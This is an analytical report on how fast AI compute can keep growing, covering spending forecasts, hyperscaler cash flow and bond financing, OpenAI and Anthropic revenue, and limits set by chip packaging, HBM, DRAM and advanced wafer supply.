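Most published forecasts cover spending, not compute. The last two columns of this table convert them to compute, assuming that chip spending grows as fast as the spending in each forecast and that price-performance improves by 45% a year.

| Forecast | Years | Growth in spending per year | Growth in new capacity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cloud companies' capex (TrendForce, October 2026) | 2026–2027 | 1.6-fold | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
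| World AI investment (Goldman Sachs, November 2026) | 2026–2027 | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 10 months |
| AI infrastructure capex (Goldman Sachs, December 2026) | 2026–2028 | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 10 months |
| Compute spending (Lee and Greenbaum, April 2026) | 2026–2031 | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Hyperscaler capex (analysts' consensus, August 2026) | 2027–2029 | about 1.05-fold | 1.5-fold | 20 months |

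Forecasters expect growth to be slightly slower than the current trend for the next year or two. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. It had previously forecast a 50% rise. Goldman Sachs expects world AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to World Journal's *AI投資降溫？* (2026).

A Goldman report of December 3 covers one more year. Eastmoney's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026) gives its forecasts of global AI infrastructure spending as $861 billion in 2026, $1.34 trillion in 2027 and $2.01 trillion in 2028. Goldman also expects companies to deploy 20, 35 and 57 gigawatts of AI data centers in those years, which allows a rough check that doesn't depend on chip prices. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year while its data centers' power capacity has tripled each year, so each watt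 has supported about a third more compute every year. If the same improvement applies to Goldman's gigawatts, the amount of new compute grows 2.3-fold in 2027 and 2.2-fold in 2028, almost the same as the estimate based on spending.

The 2028 figure is much less certain than the 2027 one. Goldman considers only about 35 of the 57 gigawatts relatively low-risk, and the rest depends on projects that haven't started. If companies deployed only those 35 gigawatts, new capacity would grow by about a third that year.

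CNA reports that Goldman expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from an annual rate of just over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of US GDP, by the end of 2027. *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026) explains that the peak Goldman expects in early 2027 is in the amount added to AI investment, relative to GDP, while the level of investment keeps rising.

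The longer forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. Lee and Greenbaum expect annual spending to rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.64 trillion in 2031, with an increase of only 4% in the last year. Wall Street analysts expect even slower growth. Their consensus, according to Slok, is that hyperscaler capex will be roughly 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, which means that spending would grow only about as fast as the economy.

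These long-range numbers deserve little weight. Lee and Greenbaum present theirs as a scenario built on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's revenue in March 2026, not as a prediction of demand. Goldman's December forecast for 2028 is already 65% higher than theirs, though it uses a different method.

Analysts' forecasts of capex have also been far too low. The consensus for the five hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2027 has risen by an average of 183% since the first estimates, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). The estimate for Alphabet alone went from $82 billion to $301 billion. If actual capex in 2029 exceeded the current forecast by 183%, it would be about 8.5% of GDP instead of 3%. Spending would then have grown a little over 70% a year from 2027, enough for a nine-month doubling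 time. This calculation illustrates how uncertain the consensus is, but the 2029 forecast could also prove too high.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, from the spring of 2025, made a more detailed case for a slowdown. It looked at the largest systems for training a single model, not the world's total compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times as much compute as GPT-4's system, or 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of such systems was rising about 2.35-fold a year, very close to the 2.3-fold annual growth in spending that a seven-month doubling time requires.

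At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was just about plausible but the 2030 figure probably was not, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

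Readers raised two objections. The first was that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear, which could make data centers 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would take less than three years off the 22. The second objection was that the supply of chips would keep growing even if investment slowed. The reader who raised it expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per area of silicon 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold. That is a doubling time of about 19 months, compared with 25 months for Nesov's 1.4-fold. Both rates are far below today's, so the disagreement is about how severe the slowdown would be.

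Growth could also slow before anyone runs out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before committing to the next. Larger projects take longer to complete, so each stage takes longer than the last. Spending rises tenfold in less than three years if it grows 2.3-fold a year, and in a little over four years if it grows 1.7-fold. If a tenfold stage took six years, spending would grow about 47% a year and new capacity would double every 11 months.

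## Who pays: cash flow, debt and AI revenue

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers bought chips with money from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services. By the third quarter of 2026, that money no longer covered the cost. Further growth now depends on how much lenders and shareholders will contribute, and eventually on how much customers pay for AI.

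### Capex overtakes cash flow

*Operating cash flow* is the cash a business generates before it invests in anything. *Free cash flow* is what remains after capital spending:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − cash capex

A profitable company can have negative free cash flow. If it pays $100 for a server that should last five years, all $100 leaves its bank account at once, but its accountants subtract only about $20 a year from profits, a charge called depreciation.

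In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted trends to company filings from the second quarter of 2023 onwards, which showed capex growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The projected date could be about a quarter earlier or later, depending on where the cash-flow trend started.

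The projection was about right. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Their operating cash flow was about $181 billion.

| Q3 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Crossover Epoch AI projected |
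|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | 63.8 | 45.2 | +18.6 | Q3 2028 |
| Total | 181.3 | 207.4 | −26.1 | |

The shortfall was more than twice the $12 billion that the investment bank Jefferies had forecast in August, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). Free cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta turned negative well before Epoch AI's dates. Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Meta's case is less clear because its capex figure includes repayments on some leases, which Epoch AI leaves out. Without those repayments, Meta's free cash flow might still have been slightly positive.

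Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, started spending more on capex than it generated in operating cash flow earlier. In the fiscal year that ended in May, it spent $55.7 billion on capex and generated $32 billion in operating cash flow, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

Some press reports overstated Amazon's quarterly shortfall, which was $33.5 billion. The Straits Times' *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026) describes a "massive cash burn in the third quarter" and gives a figure of $42.4 billion, but Amazon (2026) reported that amount for the twelve months to September. By coincidence, Amazon's operating cash flow for the quarter alone was also $42.4 billion. Amazon had reported an outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, so the twelve-month total worsened by $34.8 billion in three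 months. That change is consistent with the $33.5 billion shortfall if free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, which dropped out of the total, was about $1.3 billion.

The five hyperscalers' operating cash flow rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, to a record $543 billion, according to Murugaboopathy's *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026). But their capex doubled to $557 billion, exceeding operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011.

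### Bonds, shares and leases

The five companies first saved money by buying back fewer of their own shares. Murugaboopathy reports that they cut buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later. The $68 billion they saved covers a little over 40% of the fall in their free cash flow. They can't repeat the saving, because Microsoft now accounts for nearly all the remaining buybacks.

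Bonds are the largest outside source of money. Hyperscalers sold more than $370 billion of them between January and early November 2026, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. That was about a fifth of all US investment-grade corporate bonds (those rating agencies consider relatively safe) sold in that period. In all of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt, and that debt paid for about a third of their capex, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

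Other totals differ because they count different borrowers and kinds of debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

Share sales have returned as well. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter and $28.7 billion from bonds, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The total of $41.1 billion is more than four times its $9.1 billion shortfall for the quarter, but Alphabet has to spend another $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

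Meta plans to raise more. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* reports that the company will sell $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones. It may then sell up to $60 billion more at market prices, starting in 2027.

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips for AI data centers, expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares between them. When chipmakers finance their customers, they fund some of the demand for their own chips. The amount here is small, at less than 4% of Meta's planned capex this year.

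Leases let a company use buildings or chips without paying for them up front. In one recent deal, an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, which will make principal payments of about $40 billion. The value of leases that Microsoft has signed but that haven't started yet rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Free cash flow doesn't include these future payments, so it understates how much the companies have promised to spend. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including debt and off-balance-sheet commitments, at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

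### How investors and lenders reacted

The four largest companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, including about half a trillion at Alphabet, whose shares fell 13%. Capex was only one reason, as Google's search advertising had slowed and Amazon gave a weak forecast for the holiday season. But Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) describes a broader worry in October about whether AI investments would pay off soon enough.

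Lenders are also asking for more compensation for risk. In October the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about $325,000. The costs for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records, though much lower ones. In September, AI-related companies paid about 1.15 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, compared with 0.78 points for investment-grade companies in general, according to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026).

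So far this premium is too small to matter much. An extra 0.37 percentage points on $370 billion of bonds costs about $1.4 billion a year, less than the four largest companies spend on capex in a day.

The general level of interest rates and the total amount lenders are willing to supply seem more likely to limit borrowing. Sales of investment-grade bonds slowed sharply in October, when some US government bond yields reached their highest level since 2002. By late October, companies had sold only about $79 billion that month, compared with $140 billion in July, previously the slowest month of the year, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. Several companies postponed sales. But investors have continued to offer to buy more hyperscaler bonds than were for sale.

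*Unternehmensanleihen* reports a warning from the rating agency Fitch that a bond market dominated by fewer industries may be riskier as a whole, and that prices could swing if government yields stay high or investors lose confidence in the hyperscalers. Fitch isn't predicting that Amazon or Alphabet will default. It expects the capex of the non-financial companies it rates to peak at about $3 trillion worldwide in 2027, without a marked fall afterwards.

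### Plans for 2027

None of this has led the companies to plan for lower spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capex in 2027 to be "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion. Alphabet's finance chief expects a large increase on this year's $195 to $205 billion, according to Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026). SpaceX plans to more than triple its investment, from $88 billion to $278 billion. Microsoft lowered its current forecast slightly, from $175 billion to $170 billion.

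Neither Amazon nor Alphabet has given a figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter used the companies' contracts, leases and capacity targets to estimate a total of $1.09 trillion for the five hyperscalers, including $285 billion for Amazon and $255 billion for Alphabet.

Much of the money is already committed. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), and Meta has committed about $825 billion. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they would also make a fall in demand more damaging to the companies.

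This rough projection estimates how much outside money the current growth rate would need. It assumes that the five companies' capex grows 70% a year from $800 billion in 2026, about the rate required for a nine-month doubling time, and that their operating cash flow keeps growing 29% a year from $720 billion.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $720 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
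| 2027 | $930 billion | $1,360 billion | $430 billion |
| 2028 | $1,200 billion | $2,310 billion | $1,110 billion |

The 2027 gap looks manageable because Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell about that much in bonds that year, $420 billion. The 2028 gap looks harder to fund. It equals about 60% of the record amount that all companies raised in the US investment-grade bond market in 2026 through early November. To pay for 2028 capex from their own cash, hyperscalers would have to increase operating cash flow by about 79% a year instead of 29%.

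Analysts' estimates of the gap are lower because they expect less spending. Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026) cites a London research firm that puts the gap at $600 billion through 2028 for the four largest companies, assuming capex of $1.8 trillion. If the $1.8 trillion includes 2026, it is probably too low, because the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion that year and more in 2027.

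### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

Borrowing only postpones payment, since lenders expect AI customers to cover the cost eventually. Many of those customers pay the hyperscalers indirectly, through OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute.

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Its compute bill has also grown, from around $3 billion in the first quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. At May's rate, Anthropic would take in about $11 billion a quarter, almost twice its compute bill for the second quarter.

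OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Less is known about its recent revenue.

If Anthropic's fourth quarter resembles its third, the two companies will spend about $80 billion on compute this year, compared with world AI investment of around $1 trillion. A lab pays rent every year for a chip that its owner buys once, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but five years of rent at this rate would still come to only $400 billion, less than half of one year's investment. The rest of the money to cover that investment has to come from other AI customers, internal uses such as advertising, or further growth at the labs.

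### How long the labs can outgrow the world

So far the labs have grown faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts.

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that this can't go on for long. You's example starts with the two companies at 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple theirs every year while the total only triples, their share grows by a third each year:

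share after *n* years = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

You offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. The date when the labs run out of room depends heavily on the two growth rates, and the October trend in chip sales suggests that the world total will soon grow closer to 2.5-fold a year than threefold.

| End of | Labs' share if world compute triples yearly | If it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
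| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |

If the world's compute grows at the slower rate, the labs run out of compute to add in 2029 instead of 2031. In practice they would run out sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute and need much of it themselves.

The labs' growth may slow before then. OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. You takes 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean OpenAI's power grows 2.5-fold a year. With a third more compute per watt each year, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic grew at the same rate and the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would again take about five years to reach 80% of the total.

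Today the labs can quadruple their compute partly by renting a larger share of chips that companies would have bought anyway. If the labs came to use most of the chips, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total compute, and their own customers would have to pay for nearly all further growth.

### Bubble or shortage?

Sceptics argue that AI revenue is far too small for the investment. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, and puts actual revenue at $50 to $100 billion. Those figures date from early 2026, and Anthropic's revenue alone has since come close to $50 billion a year.

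Depreciation gives another way to estimate the revenue needed. The four largest companies' depreciation was $44.5 billion in the second quarter. If they kept spending $207 billion a quarter, depreciation would eventually rise to nearly that amount, because each year they would write off about as much as they bought. Their costs would then be about $650 billion a year higher than today, not counting electricity.

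Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned $126 billion from cloud services in the second quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, their yearly cloud revenue would rise by $650 billion in about two and a half years. So the spending could pay off, but only if cloud revenue keeps growing this fast for several years and capex levels off. If capex keeps rising 70% a year, the revenue needed to pay it off will grow faster than cloud revenue.

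Some of the reported profits also depend on the AI boom. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic is one of Amazon's large cloud customers, so if Anthropic's prospects worsened, Amazon could lose both investment gains and revenue.

The opposite case is that customers want more compute than anyone can supply. According to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast as it arrives. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Alphabet has also had to rent outside computing power to meet demand, and its finance chief warned that this could reduce profit margins.

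Anthropic's deal with xAI, now part of SpaceX, is even stronger evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with about 300,000 H100e and part of a second one. Even if the second data center's share doubled the compute, the full price would be about $25,000 per H100e a year, close to the cost of buying an H100 outright. Anthropic wouldn't have agreed to that price if it had cheaper options.

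Cloud profits are also evidence against a glut today. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from 24% of revenue to 36% in a year, while revenue doubled. Excess capacity would normally push prices and margins down. But margins are overstated during a construction boom, because companies don't depreciate chips and buildings until they start using them.

The evidence for a shortage in 2026 is therefore good, but it is little help in predicting demand in 2028. Companies are ordering now for data centers that will open in one to three years, and they have to guess what customers will pay then. As Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* points out, returns would fall if demand weakened before the new capacity filled. A shortage today can even make a later glut more likely, because every supplier responds to it at once.

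### Reading expectations from investment

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect at least to break even on their AI investment, and work out how productive AI would have to become for them to do so. Their method, which economists call *revealed preference*, is to infer what people believe from what they do.

In their model, the best amount of capital for a company to own is proportional to its productivity. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies want *m* times as much capital, and they invest heavily until they have it. Before the boom, they only replace what wears out. If a fraction *δ* of capital wears out each year and companies make the whole adjustment in one year:

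investment in the boom ÷ normal investment = (*m* − 1 + *δ*) ÷ *δ*

The five hyperscalers' estimated capex for 2027 is about seven times what they spent in 2022, so *m* is about 1 + 6*δ*. If 20% of capital wears out each year, *m* is 2.2, and if a third does, it is 3. Wachter and Wachter estimate 2.7. The result is similar if we spread the adjustment over several years. With 20% wear a year, the companies' spending since 2022 roughly triples their capital by the end of 2027.

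A single boom of this size would imply about 5 percentage points of extra cumulative US growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further booms, each with a 50% chance per year for two years, and their scenarios range up to 58 points. By comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI can do, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

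The arithmetic is fairly sound, but it measures how much capital the companies are building. That is evidence about productivity only if the companies are right that their investment will pay off. The same method, applied to telecoms companies in 2000, would have implied a productivity boom just before many of them failed.

Companies may also invest for reasons other than higher total output. Google might spend heavily on AI to stop a rival from taking its search business, even if the winner earned no more than Google does now. Each company's investment could then make sense for its own shareholders while the industry as a whole earned a poor return. In that case, the model would overestimate the productivity gain.

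The model makes two further assumptions that matter in 2026. It treats all spending growth as real, so higher equipment prices look like more capital. It also assumes that companies can easily raise whatever money they need. If lenders set limits, investment reflects what lenders will finance as well as what managers expect, and it could fall even if managers remained just as optimistic about AI.

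## Limits in chip and memory manufacturing

Chip supply limits even buyers with enough money, because factories are growing more slowly than their customers' budgets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, expects its sales to grow 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), while the large cloud companies are roughly doubling their capital spending. Part of the difference goes into higher prices, mostly for memory this year.

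### From design to server

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips. The design determines how much each chip can do but not how many can be made, and it has to fit a manufacturing process. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process and product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years.

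Production begins with lithography, which prints the circuit onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028, but it expects demand to exceed both increases.

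TSMC processes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped in 2025 drew on a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers from the "3-nanometer" to "5-nanometer" generations. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of them. Smartphones, PCs and networking equipment also need these wafers.

HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make it by stacking several DRAM chips. DRAM is the working memory in every phone and computer. The same four designers bought more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025.

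About eight weeks before a finished chip ships, TSMC mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a packaging method called CoWoS. CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Nvidia will get 595,000 wafers in 2026, or 60% of the total, according to figures reproduced in Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* That implies nearly 1 million wafers for all customers, compared with Epoch's estimate of about 600,000 for 2025.

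Finally, manufacturers assemble the chips into servers. They had delivered about 48,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks by the end of 2025. Assembly is probably the easiest stage to expand, because it needs nothing as scarce as an EUV machine.

| Stage | Recent capacity | AI's share | Planned expansion | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | About 65 machines in 2026 | Between memory's and logic's | About 85 machines in 2027, perhaps 110 in 2028 | Chipmakers are already ordering for 2028 |
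| Advanced wafers | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | 12% | 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027, new 3-nanometer fabs in 2028 | Two years or more for a fab |
| HBM | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Over 90% | Higher capex at SK Hynix and Micron in 2027 | Two years or more for a fab |
| CoWoS packaging | About 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 80–85% | About 1 million wafers in 2026, more packaging plants later | About a year for the last near-doubling |

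TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Few of them will add capacity soon. UDN's *整理包* (2026) reports that TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing machines, but production won't start until the third quarter of 2027. New 3-nanometer fabs in Tainan and Japan should follow in 2028.

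Memory makers face similar delays. Micron raised its investment plans in September 2026, mostly to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. The new cleanrooms will be ready from late 2028 onward, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

### How many doublings reallocation leaves

AI chip production can grow in three ways, and their effects multiply:

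growth in AI compute sold = growth in a component's total supply × growth in AI's share of it × growth in compute per unit of the component

New fabs raise total output, taking wafers and memory from phones and computers raises AI's share of that output, and better chips raise the compute AI gets from its share. Reallocation is quickest because the factories already exist, but AI's share can't exceed 100%. If AI already takes a share *s*, that share can double only log₂(1/*s*) more times.

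| Component | AI's share | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Over 90% | Less than 0.2 |
| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| All DRAM and NAND | About 50% | 1 |
| EUV machine time | Between memory's and logic's | 1 to 3 |
| Advanced wafers | 12% | 3 |

These are upper bounds, since AI will not use every wafer and memory chip. The figure for advanced wafers is especially generous because it counts only AI chips. AI servers also contain processors (CPUs), and Wei said that agents are increasing demand for those too. High-performance computing, a category that includes both AI chips and CPUs, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

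The table suggests that packaging and HBM limit production before other components do, and which of the two is tighter has changed over time. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, that shortage eased and HBM became the tighter limit. But in July 2026 Wei said that packaging supply was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method from Intel.

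A rough calculation supports Wei. Average CoWoS capacity doubled in 2025 while the compute sold grew 2.7-fold, so each packaging wafer carried about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. If that improvement continued in 2026, a 1.65-fold rise in packaging capacity would allow compute to grow about 2.1-fold, somewhat less than the recent trend of 2.5-fold. Packaging can still be expanded more quickly than memory, because TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity in a year before and Intel can add more.

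### The memory shortage

The shortage has spread well beyond HBM. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory that stores files (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

Forecasters keep pushing back the date when they expect the memory shortage to end. In February IDC expected no relief before mid-2027, according to MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026). It now expects relief only in the second half of 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026). SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Memory makers benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because buyers who fear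 a long shortage sign longer and more expensive contracts. IDC doesn't sell memory, so it lacks that incentive, but it has also pushed its date back by at least a year.

AI needs so much memory because each new generation of chips carries more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent of compute, compared with 80 for an H100. Demand for HBM has therefore grown faster than compute since the H100.

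Total memory supply is growing far more slowly than sales of AI compute. @IT's *「安価なメモリ」の時代は終焉へ* reports IDC's early forecast that DRAM supply would rise only 16% in 2026. If supply kept rising at that rate and AI's share rose from half to all of it within two years, AI would have 2 × 1.16², or 2.7 times, as much memory as today. Compute sold would grow 6.25-fold over the same period if it kept doubling every nine months.

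The next table shows how fast AI compute could grow if every H100e kept needing the same amount of memory.

| Yearly growth in DRAM supply | AI's memory after two years, at most | Doubling time until then | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.7-fold | 17 months | 56 months |
| 30% | 3.4-fold | 14 months | 32 months |

The higher rate may be closer to the truth. Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026) reports that SK Hynix expects its DRAM sales volume to rise about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, as it finishes bringing a new fab up to full production. However, one strong quarter at one company doesn't establish an industry trend.

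Even at 30%, continuing to double compute every nine months would require chips to deliver nearly twice as much compute per gigabyte of memory within two years. Designers could achieve this by speeding up the arithmetic without changing the memory. Compute measured in H100e would then keep growing, but the capacity to run agents, which depends on memory, would grow more slowly. Memory makers can also turn more of AI's half into HBM, although servers need ordinary DRAM as well, and HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte.

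Diverting memory production from other products, such as phones, can add only a little AI compute. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, a loss of about 314 million phones, or a quarter of the market. If each phone had contained 8 gigabytes of DRAM, and HBM took three times as much silicon per gigabyte, the decline would free enough silicon to make the memory for about 2.9 million B300s. That is roughly 7 million H100e, or a little over a fifth of the new capacity projected for 2026.

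### What dearer memory does to price-performance

DRAM and HBM prices nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, cited in *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026). Prices have continued to rise, with SK Hynix's average DRAM price increasing by a further percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter.

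Most of the extra money has gone to higher prices instead of more output. SK Hynix's revenue in that quarter was 4.3 times its level a year earlier. If its output grew about as fast as IDC expected the industry's to grow, its average price more than tripled. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, a chip that sells for $100 would cost $25 to make, of which memory would be about $17. If memory prices doubled, the chip would cost about $42 to make, and the effect on buyers would depend on whether Nvidia kept its margin or accepted a lower one.

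| Nvidia's response | New price | Year's gain in price-performance | Spending growth needed for a nine-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in memory prices | $100 | 45% | 1.7-fold |
| Adds only the extra cost | $117 | 24% | 2.0-fold |
| Keeps a 75% margin | $167 | −13% | 2.9-fold |

In the worst case, a single doubling of memory prices cancels a year of progress. Buyers with long-term contracts may pay less than the prices in the news, but contracts don't protect them completely. 鲍 (2026) reports in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Micron's HBM prices for 2027 are sharply higher than this year's.

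Much of this could reverse. Micron's gross margin was 87% in its latest quarter, so memory it sells for $100 costs it about $13 to make. If supply caught up, competition could push prices down a lot, and price-performance would temporarily improve much faster than its trend.

### Wafers and lithography after 2028

Advanced wafers have been a softer limit because AI companies can outbid phone makers for them. How long that lasts depends on how fast wafer supply and compute per wafer grow. A reader of Nesov's forecast suggested rates of 1.3-fold a year for wafer supply and 1.2-fold for compute per wafer. At those rates, any growth in AI compute beyond about 1.56-fold a year has to come from AI taking a larger share of wafers.

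| Year | AI's share of advanced wafers, 9-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 25% |
| 2027 | 31% | 54% |
| 2028 | 49% | Over 100% |
| 2029 | 79% | |
| 2030 | Over 100% | |

If AI compute doubled every nine months, it would therefore require all of the world's advanced wafers in 2030, or in 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Wafer prices would rise well before then, because as AI took more of the supply, the phone and laptop makers still buying wafers would be those willing to pay the most for them.

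The assumed 1.2-fold gain per wafer may be hard to sustain. TSMC says its next major process, due in 2028, will fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area than the 2-nanometer process it introduced in late 2025, and run 10–15% faster at the same power. Together these improvements give about 1.35 times the performance, or roughly 12% a year. Better designs have to supply the rest of the gain. Epoch AI finds little or no room left to shrink the common number formats, so lower precision can't add much more.

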